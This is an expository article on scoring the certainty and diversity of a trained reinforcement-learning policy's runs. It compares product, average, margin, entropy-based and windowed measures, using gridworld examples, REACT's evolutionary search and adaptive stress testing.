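# Measuring the certainty and diversity of a trained reinforcement-learning policy's behaviour

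## What a trained policy does, and why average reward does not describe it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that provides numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Developers usually judge a trained policy by its average reward under the training conditions. This is reasonable because training is designed to increase that average, but two policies with the same average can behave very differently. Two other measurements capture some of the difference. One uses the policy's action probabilities to score how certain its choices were over a whole run, and the other scores how much its runs differ from one another.

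### A grid, an agent and a target

A gridworld, the field's standard toy problem, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) uses one called FlatGrid11, a square of 11 by 11 cells. A wall around the edge leaves 9 by 9 cells to walk on, one of which is the target. In *hyphi gym*, the software package that contains FlatGrid11, the agent sees the whole grid and can move up, right, down or left. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the target adds 50. A run ends when the agent reaches the target or after 100 steps.

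The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it is just the agent's cell, because nothing else moves. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability of action a in state s. In some cell, it might give "right" a probability of 0.55, "down" 0.35, and "up" and "left" 0.05 each. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a policy stochastic, whereas a deterministic policy maps each state to a single action. In practice, a neural network computes the probabilities. Altmann and colleagues trained their network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the network small.

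A run starts in an initial state s₀ and produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward in that sequence. Training algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, but the scores for this grid are plain sums. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on this grid, reports that its policy walked from the training start to the target in 16 steps, for a return of 50 − 16 = 34. An agent that never reaches the target scores −100.

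### One policy, many trajectories

A policy is a rule, and a trajectory is one thing that happened when an agent followed it. The probability of a particular trajectory is a chain of factors:

P(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here μ is the probability of each initial state, and p is the probability that the environment moves from one state to the next after a given action. Trajectories can vary because of the initial state, the policy's choice of actions, or the environment's transitions.

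The simplest way to see more of what a trained policy does is to start it from different cells. Altmann and colleagues trained the policy from only one cell in FlatGrid11, but it produces a trajectory from each of the 80 possible starting cells.

The environment can also be unpredictable. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, another gridworld, the ice is slippery by default, so an agent that tries to go left moves left, up or down with probability 1/3 each. Even a deterministic policy then produces different runs from the same cell. FlatGrid11's documented rules do not include slipping.

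The policy gives a probability for each move, and the agent has to choose one. In sampled execution, the agent draws a move at random according to those probabilities, so in the cell above it moves right 55% of the time. The agent always makes the most probable move in greedy execution, also called argmax.

Greedy execution can do much worse than sampling from the same policy. Suppose that, in two neighbouring cells in the middle of the grid, the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.55 in the left cell and "left" a probability of 0.55 in the right cell. A greedy agent that enters either cell will move back and forth between them until the step limit. A sampling agent makes some other move 45% of the time, so its chance of making ten of these back-and-forth moves in a row is 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400. In a grid without randomness, a greedy agent that returns to any cell it has already visited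 will never leave that loop, because it always takes the same action in the same state.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how much the rule matters on ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. For each game Keshari took six trained networks, ran each one both ways on levels outside the training set, and added a player that presses buttons at random. Five of the eight games show the range:

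| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In miner, the same weights score five times as much as random play when actions are sampled from the policy, but about half as much as random play when the most probable action is always taken. In fruitbot greedy execution does better, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other. The gap is small in starpilot, where the policies' probabilities were the most sharply peaked, because sampling nearly always picks the most probable action when that action has almost all the probability. Many papers never discuss which method they use. Keshari found eleven ProcGen codebases that test on held-out levels, and all of them sample their policy-gradient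 agents' actions, nine without an explicit choice at the point where the evaluation runs.

Keshari suggests that greedy agents repeat a failing sequence that random moves would eventually break, as in the two-cell loop, but did not isolate that cause. Another possible explanation was that several ProcGen buttons do the same thing, so the most likely move can have its probability split between them and greedy play can choose a different move. Merging those buttons did not help, and greedy play in miner and heist still scored below random play. The effect of removing sampling is also unpredictable in continuous control, where actions are real numbers. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) reports that returns without sampling were much lower in a task called MyoLeg, under all three versions of one training set-up, but as good or better for four out of five policies in a task called Dog-Stand.

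Measured certainty and diversity both depend on whether the policy acts greedily or samples its actions. In a deterministic environment, greedy execution from one starting state always gives the same trajectory, so any variety has to come from different starting states. Greedy execution also hides the action probabilities, because a run looks the same whether the chosen action had probability 0.30 or 0.99 at each step.

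### What a score from the training start leaves out

Because a policy can produce different runs from the same initial state, *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures performance as the expected return, the average over all the runs the policy would generate, weighted by how often each occurs. The problem with this weighting is that situations the training conditions rarely or never produce have little or no effect on the average.

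In FlatGrid11, the score of 34 depended on the policy's output in only 16 cells. The score came from a greedy run of 16 steps, and a greedy run that reaches the target cannot visit any cell twice. In the other 64 non-target cells, the policy could have chosen any action without changing the score.

A policy that does well from one start may also do well from others, because the agent explores while it trains, and a neural network that has learned to go right in one cell will tend to go right in the next. According to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), a policy that acted optimally in every state it could reach during training would also succeed from any start among those states. Every cell of the flat grid is reachable from every other, so such a policy would succeed from any cell. But a good return from one start does not show that the policy acts optimally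 in every reachable state, and in the experiments the policy often doesn't.

When Altmann and colleagues moved the agent's starting position in 2024, most runs still reached the target, but some failed, and the 2025 paper describes starts from which the agent comes to a standstill. In a second grid, with holes that end the run and cost 50 points, a policy that scored 36 in training scored slightly below −50 from certain other cells. They had stopped training early in both grids, just as the agent began to succeed, so that there would be failures to find. These cases therefore show that a policy can score well in training and behave badly from other starts, but they provide little evidence of how common this is.

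Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more telling comparison. They took a policy that had learned from expert demonstrations and trained it further on 50 fixed tasks in each of several gridworlds, once with PPO and once with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. They then moved the agent's start, often into a different room, while keeping the task solvable. In the gridworld called Four Rooms the success rates were:

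| Policy | Usual starts | Moved starts |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| REINFORCE | 89.6% | 82.7% |
| PPO | 89.2% | 15.3% |

The last two were indistinguishable when run from the usual starting states. PPO training had raised the score by 19 points but removed most of the ability to solve the task from other starting states.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows how this can happen. An agent in a corridor with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, must fetch a key from one end and carry it to a door at the other. It always starts at position 2. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it never reaches position 3 or beyond without it, so the policy can ignore whether the agent has the key and rely on position alone. This does not reduce its reward during training. But if the agent starts at position 6 without the key, it heads straight for the door and earns nothing.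 Suau built the corridor to expose this habit, and a different training signal largely prevented it there, so training from a single start can produce the habit but does not have to.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that policies trained from a narrow range of starting states often failed in regions they had not seen. It also found that a narrow range made learning faster, which helps explain why people keep using one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a gridworld policy that in effect memorises the route from start to goal and gets stuck when the start moves.

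Averaging over many starts only partly fixes this. Suppose one policy averages 40 points from nine starts in ten but never reaches the goal from the tenth, where it scores −100. Its average is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26. A policy that slowly reaches the goal from every start, in about 24 steps, also averages 26, so the average doesn't distinguish a serious defect from slowness. Hamid and colleagues make the same criticism of success rates averaged over tasks, which can look good even when the policy solves only some of the tasks.

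### How sure, and how varied

The first thing to measure about a fixed policy is its certainty during a run, meaning the probability it gave to the actions the agent took. Two policies can lead a greedy agent along the same 16 cells to the same return of 34, even though one gives every move a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.40. If the agent sampled its actions instead, it would often leave that route under the second policy.

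The return is also a poor guide to how much the policy's runs differ. If the start and the target lie in opposite corners of the 81 open cells, the shortest route takes eight horizontal and eight vertical steps, in any order. All 12,870 such routes have a return of 34. An agent that follows one of these routes but stalls one cell before the target gets −100, even though its path is almost identical to the completed route.

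The flat grid has only 80 starts, so it is easy to try them all. In a robot-arm task from their 2025 paper, Altmann and colleagues describe the gripper's starting position with 27 binary digits, which gives about 134 million starts, so they have to choose which to run. Their method, REACT, chooses them by evolutionary search, a trial-and-error procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. The search begins with a population of ten random starts. It runs the policy, which stays fixed throughout, from each start and gives the resulting trajectory a score, called its fitness, which the search tries to raise. Selection picks the fitter starts as parents. Crossover combines two parents, so a start in row 2, column 7 and one in row 8, column 3 might produce a start in row 2, column 3. Mutation makes a small random change, in this case flipping one binary digit. The search then runs the policy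 from the new starts, keeps the best ten of the old and new starts, and repeats the process for 40 rounds in these experiments.

The results of such a search depend on the fitness function, and researchers define it differently. Some multiply the action probabilities of a run together and others average a score over its steps, and the two methods can rank the same runs in opposite orders. Altmann and colleagues treat low probabilities as a sign of potential weakness, but a policy may also split its probability between two equally good moves. REACT looks for runs that differ from one another, but a search could instead look for the least certain runs or, as fault-finding searches do, for runs in which the policy fails.

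## Two ways to turn action probabilities into a certainty score

A 16-step run produces 16 probabilities, one for each action the agent took. A certainty score reduces them to a single number. Researchers either multiply the probabilities, which gives the chance that the policy would choose this whole sequence of actions, or average a score over the steps, which gives the certainty of a typical decision.

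### The probability of a sequence of choices

Grouping the factors of P(τ), the probability of a trajectory, by their source gives

P(τ) = μ(s₀) × [π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …] × [p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …]

The bracket of π factors is the policy's part of the probability. It is the product measure, and a compact way to write it is

L(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)

where ∏ₜ means "multiply over all steps t".

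Leaving out the other factors matters when the environment is unpredictable. On the slippery ice of *Frozen Lake*, where each movement has a probability of 1/3, any particular ten-step trajectory of a deterministic policy has a probability of about (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,000. L(τ) for that trajectory is still 1, because the policy gave each action a probability of 1 and all the randomness came from the ice.

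In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, μ and p are always 1, so L(τ) is the probability of the whole run under sampled execution, and it sums to 1 over all the runs the policy could produce. A run with L = 0.2 will turn up twice as often as one with L = 0.1. In a random environment, L(τ) is only the probability that the policy picks these actions if the environment responds at each step as it did in the recording.

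The main argument for multiplying is that it gives the probability of a specific event, which a developer can check by running the policy many times. In the flat grid, two policies lead a greedy agent along the same 16 cells, but one gives every move a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.40. For the first, L = 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72, so an agent that samples its actions will follow exactly that route in about 72 runs out of 100. For the second, L = 0.40¹⁶, or about 1 in 2.3 million. The size of this gap is not obvious from the per-step probabilities.

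A greedy agent chooses its actions deterministically, so L(τ) has a different meaning for a greedy run. It is the probability that an agent sampling actions from the same network would have made the same choices, given the same responses from the environment.

Long products are awkward to handle. A thousand steps at a probability of 0.40 give a number of around 10⁻³⁹⁸, which is too small for the standard number format on a computer, so the result rounds to zero. Taking logarithms solves this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

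−log L(τ) = Σₜ −log π(aₜ|sₜ)

An action's surprisal is −log of its probability. An action with a probability of 1 adds nothing to a run's total surprisal, while an action with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. The total surprisal is −log of the product of the action probabilities, so both scores rank runs from most to least certain in the same order.

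The sum also makes it easier to search for likely behaviour. If the length of each step is its surprisal, the most probable path between two states is also the shortest, so a standard shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find it. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for likely sequences to show people what an agent had learned. They built a graph from a record of the agent's moves between states, then used a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm to find likely routes from a state the agent valued little to one it valued highly. Their path probabilities include the environment's transitions as well as the agent's choices, so they correspond more closely to P(τ) than to L(τ).

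### The link with entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread over its options. For a policy in state s it is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which is zero when one action is certain and log N when N actions are equally likely. The formula contains the same −log π(a|s) as the surprisal of a single step, and this leads to an exact relation between the product measure and entropy.

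An agent in state s samples action a with probability π(a|s), and the surprisal of that action is −log π(a|s). The expected surprisal of the next action is the sum of each action's surprisal multiplied by its probability, which equals the policy's entropy in that state, H(s).

A run is a series of such steps, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Averaging over all the runs that the policy could produce therefore gives

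E[−log L(τ)] = E[Σₜ H(sₜ)]

where E stands for that average. In words, the expected negative logarithm of the product measure equals the expected sum of the step entropies.

For example, a policy in cell A moves right or down with probability 0.5 each. Moving right leads to cell B, where one action is certain. Moving down leads to cell C, where the policy splits evenly between two actions. Three runs are possible. The one through B has L = 0.5 and a surprisal of 1 bit, and the two through C each have L = 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits. The average surprisal is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Adding up entropies gives the same average, because every run passes through A, which contributes 1 bit, and half of them pass through C, which contributes 1 more bit, for an average of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits.

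The relation holds even when runs have different lengths, because whether a step takes place depends only on what happened before it. It does require the agent to sample its actions from the policy. A greedy agent always takes the action with the lowest surprisal, so its surprisal at each step is at most the policy's entropy in that state, and usually less.

The same calculation works for the other factors of P(τ). The average surprisal of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the starting state, plus the expected entropy of the policy's choices, plus the expected entropy of the environment's responses. Another advantage of the product measure is that it isolates the share of the variation between runs that comes from the policy's own randomness.

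### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses likelihood to find failures of safety-critical systems in simulation. Lee and colleagues introduced it to test a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, searching for the most likely trajectories that end in a mid-air collision. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses much the same formulation for ships.

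A simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. The tester chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and watches for a failure. If the tester can choose any disturbance, finding a failure is often too easy, because a large enough disturbance will make almost any system fail, and a crash that requires a once-in-a-million-years storm is of little practical interest. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure.

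*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal problem:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

E is the set of failure states, such as collisions, and the condition is that the run must end in one of them. Here a is a disturbance, which is an action of the tester rather than the policy, and P is the probability of the trajectory in the simulator.

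The search for these disturbances is a reinforcement-learning problem. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a second agent acts as an adversary to the system under test. At each step it observes the simulator's state, chooses a disturbance and receives a reward, which is higher for failures and for more likely disturbances. The likelihood of each disturbance comes from a disturbance model, which engineers write from expert knowledge or fit to data. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator starts each step by carrying out the adversary's action, then lets the system under test respond, and finally returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.

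Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, but the probability of a sequence is the product of its steps' probabilities. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) explains that the adversary's reward therefore uses the logarithm of each step's probability, since these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the sequence's probability.

Suppose an aircraft controller fails in two simulated runs of three steps each. The first run has three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 0.1. The second has two calm steps, each with a probability of 0.8, and one violent gust with a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.001 for the first run and 0.000064 for the second, so the first is about 16 times as likely, and engineers would have good reason to examine it first. Averaging the probabilities would instead rank the second run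 first, with 0.53 against 0.10.

This is a strong case for multiplying, but adaptive stress testing multiplies the probabilities of the disturbances, which belong to the p factors that L(τ) leaves out. The system under test contributes no factor. If that system is a greedy policy and the disturbances are the only source of randomness, the product is complete, because the states determine the policy's actions. If the policy samples its actions, the probability of a failing run also includes L(τ), so a tester who wants the most likely failure overall has to multiply the two products.

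A failure that scores high in adaptive stress testing can come from a policy that was nearly certain at every step or from one that was uncertain throughout. The method supports using likelihood to rank failures, but it provides no evidence that L(τ) helps find them.

### Averaging the action probabilities

REACT, the evolutionary search that chooses starting states for a fixed policy, uses an average. Altmann and colleagues define the certainty of a trajectory as

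C(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ π(a|s)

where |τ| is the length of the trajectory and the sum runs over its pairs of states and actions. They call it the "cumulative normalized action probability". A reader could take "cumulative" to mean that the probabilities accumulate by multiplication, as they do in L(τ), but the formula adds them and divides by the number of steps, so C(τ) is an ordinary arithmetic mean. This is the definition in the preprint of April 2024. Altmann and colleagues presented REACT at a conference the same year, and the journal *SN Computer Science* published the extended study by Altmann and colleagues in April 2026.

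The average, C(τ), suits this search because it makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. Runs in the flat grid can last from one step to 100, and the score should not depend mainly on how long the agent took. If a policy gives each chosen action a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 over ten steps or a hundred, while the product falls from 0.35 to 0.00003. C(τ) also always lies between 0 and 1 when actions come from a finite list.

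The bounded scale matters even more because REACT combines certainty with measures of how varied the runs are. Altmann and colleagues pair each run's certainty with its local diversity, the share of the state space that the run covers, and calculate how far each pair lies from those of the other runs. They do not weight the two numbers because they consider every component already normalised. With L(τ) in place of C(τ), most long runs would score almost exactly zero and certainty would hardly affect the distances. With surprisal, certainty would dominate the distances, since a hundred steps at a probability of 0.40 have a total surprisal of 92, while the diversity score cannot exceed 1.

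REACT removes consecutive repetitions of a state from a run before it calculates the fitness, so the average doesn't cover every step. Suppose an agent takes five steps with a probability of 0.9 each, then pushes against a wall for the remaining 95 steps with a probability of 0.4 each. The average over all 100 steps is (5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.4)/100 = 0.425. If the whole standstill counts as one step, the average is (5 × 0.9 + 0.4)/6 = 0.82. The higher average makes the policy look confident, although the agent spent nearly all its time on an action with a probability of only 0.4. Removing repetitions makes paths easier to compare, but measuring how certain the policy was over time requires calculating the score on the full run.

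### How sampling changes the average

The value of C(τ) differs between sampled and greedy execution. If the agent samples, it takes action a with probability π(a|s), and that step then contributes π(a|s) to the sum. The expected contribution is

Σₐ π(a|s) · π(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s)²

Σₐ π(a|s)² is the probability that two independent draws from the policy in the same state would give the same action. It equals 1 when one action is certain and reaches its minimum of 1/N when all N actions are equally likely. The REACT score of a sampled run, C(τ), therefore estimates how repeatable the policy's decisions are. For runs of a fixed length, the expected value of C(τ) is exactly the expected average of Σₐ π(a|s)² over the steps. When the agent's choices affect how long the run lasts, the match is only approximate, because the sum is divided by a length that also depends on those choices. The entropy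 relation for the product measure does not have this limitation.

A greedy agent always takes the most probable action, which has a probability of at least 1/N when there are N actions. C(τ) averages these probabilities, so for a greedy run it lies between 0.5 and 1 with two actions and between 0.25 and 1 with four. A greedy score of 0.5 therefore means that both actions were equally probable in every state if the task has two actions, but it indicates a clear preference if the task has ten. Subtracting 1/N and dividing by 1 − 1/N would put every greedy score on a scale from 0 to 1.

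In the flat-grid cell where the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.55, "down" 0.35, and "up" and "left" 0.05 each, greedy execution scores 0.55. Under sampling, the expected score is 0.55² + 0.35² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.43, and a step scores 0.05 when the agent happens to go up. In any state, the greedy score is at least as high as the expected sampled score, because a weighted average of the probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them. A gap between two studies' certainty scores may therefore come entirely from one choosing actions greedily and the other sampling them.

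The bounds also hold only when the policy chooses from a finite list of actions. In the robot-arm task, the policy chooses a force with three real-valued components, so it has a probability density over possible forces, and densities can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4, and three such independent components have a joint peak of about 63. These values also change with the units of force. Altmann and colleagues adapt their formula for local diversity to continuous state spaces but give only this form of the certainty formula, so the certainty score is normalised only for discrete actions. Multiplying has the same problem, because L(τ) would be a product of densities and the surprisal could be negative.

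### Margin: how close the choice was

The probability of the chosen action leaves out how the rest of the probability was distributed. If the chosen action had 0.50, its closest rival might have had 0.49 or 0.05. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a measure that takes the rival into account. Their method, STARLA, searches for faults, and one of the three scores it tries to minimise is what they call the certainty level:

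f₃(e) = (1/|e|) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) − max π(a|sᵢ)]

Here e is an episode (a run), and the maximum is over all actions except the chosen one. The expression in square brackets is the margin, so the certainty level is the average margin.

Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the margin because their search makes small changes to recorded episodes to try to expose a fault, and a small change is more likely to alter the agent's decision when two actions are nearly tied. If the top two actions have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, moving 0.05 from the first to the second produces a tie. They give the example of a self-driving car that is earning a high reward with a low predicted risk of collision. The search would pass over this episode if it used only its other two scores, reward and predicted fault probability, but a low margin still makes the episode a promising place to try a change.

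STARLA assumes discrete actions and a deterministic policy that takes the most probable one, so the margin runs from 0 for a tie to 1 for certainty. If the agent samples its actions instead, the margin can be negative. In the grid cell above, it is 0.20 if the agent goes right, −0.20 if it goes down and −0.50 if it goes up or left. The expected margin is −0.01, close to the value for a tie, even though right is clearly the most probable action. For a sampling agent, it would make more sense to subtract the second-highest probability from the highest, whichever action the agent drew.

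In a task with two actions, the margin adds no information to REACT's measure. The other action has probability 1 − π(a|s), so the margin is 2π(a|s) − 1, the average margin is 2C(τ) − 1, and both scores rank runs in the same order. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on one such task, Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Their other benchmark task, Mountain Car, has three actions, so the two scores can rank runs differently there.

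Both test agents used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. These estimates are not probabilities, but the softmax function is a common way to convert them. It exponentiates each estimate and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Often, the estimates are first divided by a number called the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, a margin of 0.46. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.88 and 0.12, a margin of 0.76. The temperature changes the margin without changing the network or its decisions, so certainty scores for such agents are comparable only if the conversion is the same.

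### Evenness: how spread out the options were

Sequeira and Gervasio measure what they call execution certainty by means of the whole distribution. Their score, evenness, is the entropy of the policy in a state divided by the largest entropy possible with N actions:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) / ln N

Evenness is 0 when one action is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely, so a high value means low certainty. Dividing by ln N puts tasks with different numbers of actions on the same scale. Sequeira and Gervasio score individual states and use those with extreme scores to select short video clips of an agent playing a game based on Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The natural way to score a run is to average ξ(s) over its steps.

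Unlike the action probability and the margin, evenness does not depend on which action the agent took. A greedy agent and a sampling agent in the same state get the same score, so evenness avoids the problem that sampling causes for C(τ). However, evenness does not show whether a particular choice was typical. A run of improbable actions scores the same as a run of the most probable ones if both pass through the same states.

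In their experiments, Sequeira and Gervasio estimated π(a|s) by counting how often the agent had taken each action in each state, rather than taking it from the agent's network or table. They argue that the counts preserve a record of situations that were hard to learn, and note that one could use a policy's own probabilities instead. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose an agent visits a state 1,000 times during training, picks evenly among four actions for the first 500 visits and then always moves right. The counts are 625 for "right" and 125 for each of the others, which gives an evenness of 0.77, while the finished policy has an evenness of 0 in that state.

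Counts from greedy runs after training have the opposite defect, because the agent takes the same action every time it visits a state. The estimated evenness is therefore 0 everywhere, even if the network gives the top action a probability of only 0.3. The probabilities that a finished policy produces are a better basis for judging it.

### One run, every score

Suppose a greedy agent with three actions completes a run of three steps. The policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in the first state, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in the second, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 in the third. The agent takes the first action each time. All logarithms are natural.

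| Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen action | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | product L = 0.27; average C = 0.67 |
| Surprisal | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.51 | sum = 1.31 |
| Margin | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.40 | average = 0.45 |
| Entropy | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.95 | sum = 2.29 |
| Evenness | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 | average = 0.69 |
| Expected REACT step score if sampled, Σπ² | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.44 | average = 0.56 |

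An agent that sampled its actions in these three states would make the same choices as the greedy run 27% of the time. The greedy run's surprisal is 1.31, well below the average of 2.29 for sampled actions in the same states. Its C is 0.67, above the sampled average of 0.56.

The scores differ on which step was the least certain. Step 2 is clearly the least certain by margin, because the most likely action was only 0.10 ahead of the second most likely. Steps 2 and 3 are almost equally certain by evenness, because the most likely action had a larger lead at step 3 but the remaining probability was split equally between the other two actions.

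If the agent had instead sampled the second action (probability 0.20) at the last step, the three states would be the same. The product would fall from 0.27 to 0.09, C from 0.67 to 0.53, and the average margin from 0.45 to 0.18, while the average evenness would stay at 0.69.

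## Where the product and the average disagree

Multiplying a run's action probabilities and averaging them can rank the same runs in opposite orders. Suppose an agent with four actions samples its moves from a fixed policy and produces these three runs:

| Run | Probabilities of the chosen actions | Product | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Worst three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
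| A | 5 steps at 0.80 | 0.328 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 50 steps at 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 9 steps at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The product ranks the runs A, C, B from most to least certain, while the average ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The product gives the chance that an agent starting from the same place will repeat all of a run's choices, which is about one in three for A and one in 13 for B. The average reflects how certain the individual decisions were, and every decision in B was more certain than any decision in A.

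### Length and improbable steps

The product and the average rank A and B differently because the runs have different lengths. Each step multiplies the product by a number below 1, so B's product, at 0.95 per step, starts well above A's final product and drops below it at the 22nd step. If A had run for 50 steps at 0.80, its product would be about 0.000014, far below B's 0.077. At equal length, B scores as more certain on both measures.

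A second cause of disagreement is a single very improbable step, as in run C. A run of ten steps at 0.90 has the same length and average as C, but its product is 0.349, compared with 0.091 for C. The improbable step accounts for 96% of C's total surprisal, but it is only one of the ten values in the average, so it can lower the average by at most 0.1. If its probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the average would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, while the product would fall by a factor of 1,000.

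The second cause matters much less under greedy execution. A greedy agent with four actions always takes an action with a probability of at least 0.25, so run C could not occur and no single step can divide the product by more than four, although a longer run can still shrink the product without limit.

### Geometric mean, minimum and worst window

The geometric mean removes the effect of length by taking a root of the product:

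G(τ) = L(τ)^(1/|τ|)

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log probability. Run A would score 0.80 at any length. An improbable step still lowers the score sharply, which is why C falls from second place to last. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average and equals it only when every step has the same probability, so a gap between the two means the step probabilities varied. The gap is 0.11 for C and zero for A and B.

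Unlike the product, the geometric mean G(τ) is not the probability of any event that a developer could count. A single low-probability step also lowers G(τ) less as the run gets longer. With 99 steps at probability 0.99 and one at 0.10, G(τ) is 0.97.

The minimum depends only on the weakest decision, however long the run is, so ten steps at 0.10 would score the same as run C. It also tends to fall as runs get longer, because a longer run has more chances to include a low value. Suppose that in every state the policy gives one action a probability of 0.05. An agent that samples from this policy will take such an action at least once in 40% of ten-step runs and in more than 99% of hundred-step runs, so a minimum of 0.05 mostly reflects the length of the run.

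A windowed score averages the probabilities over a fixed number of consecutive steps and keeps the lowest of these averages. It detects a stretch of hesitation that the average over the whole run would dilute, and one odd step affects it less than it affects the minimum. The width of the window can change the ranking. With a window of three steps, C scores 0.69, below A, but with five it scores 0.81, just above A. A window of one step gives the minimum, and a window as long as the run gives the ordinary average.

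### What a search finds when it minimises each score

These differences grow when a search minimises the score, because it selects the runs with the lowest values. A five-step run at 0.40 per step has a product of 0.010, while a hundred-step run at 0.95 per step has a product of 0.006. A search for the lowest product would keep the second run, even though the policy was nearly certain throughout, and its results would fill up with long, wandering runs. In the flat grid, the longest runs never reach the target, so the search would find many failures. The product would then look like a good failure detector, although counting steps would find the same runs.

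Extra steps lower the average only if they are less certain than the rest. Minimising the average therefore selects starts from which the agent stays in states where several actions are tied. It also tends to select short runs, because they have fewer confident steps to offset an uncertain one. For example, if the policy gives the winning move a probability of 0.30 in a cell next to the target, the one-step run from that cell has an average of 0.30.

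If runs are scored by their minimum probability, a single odd step can decide the ranking. A run with 99 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.26 would rank as less certain than a run at 0.30 throughout. If the agent samples its actions, the search may also select a start because of one unlikely draw, which may not recur in the next run from that start. Averaging each start's score over several runs would reduce this problem. A windowed score depends on a sustained stretch of low probabilities, which is closer to what people usually mean by hesitation, but a policy can also produce such a stretch when it crosses open ground where two directions are equally good.

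### Length and repeated states in REACT

REACT compares runs by certainty and local diversity together, rather than simply minimising certainty. Local diversity already depends on a run's length, since an agent needs more steps to visit more cells. Measuring certainty as a product would make it depend on length too.

Suppose the policy gives every chosen action a probability of 0.9, and two runs take 5 and 40 steps without revisiting a cell. They visit 6 and 41 of the 81 open cells, so their local diversities differ by 0.43. Their average certainties are the same, so the distance between their pairs of diversity and certainty values is also 0.43. Replacing the averages with the products of the action probabilities, which are 0.59 and 0.01, would raise the distance to 0.72. The policy was equally certain in both runs, so the whole increase comes from the difference in length.

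Deleting consecutive repetitions of a state, as Altmann and colleagues do, affects the two measures differently. Each deletion removes a factor of at most 1 from the product, so the product can only rise or stay the same. For the agent that takes five steps at 0.9 and then 95 steps against a wall at 0.4, it rises from around 10⁻³⁸ to 0.24.

Deletion can raise or lower the average. The average also rises in that example, but if the agent takes five hesitant steps at 0.4 and then pushes against the wall for 95 steps at 0.99, deletion lowers it from 0.96 to 0.50. The shortened run arguably gives the better picture here, because the full average mostly reflects how strongly the policy favoured one useless action.

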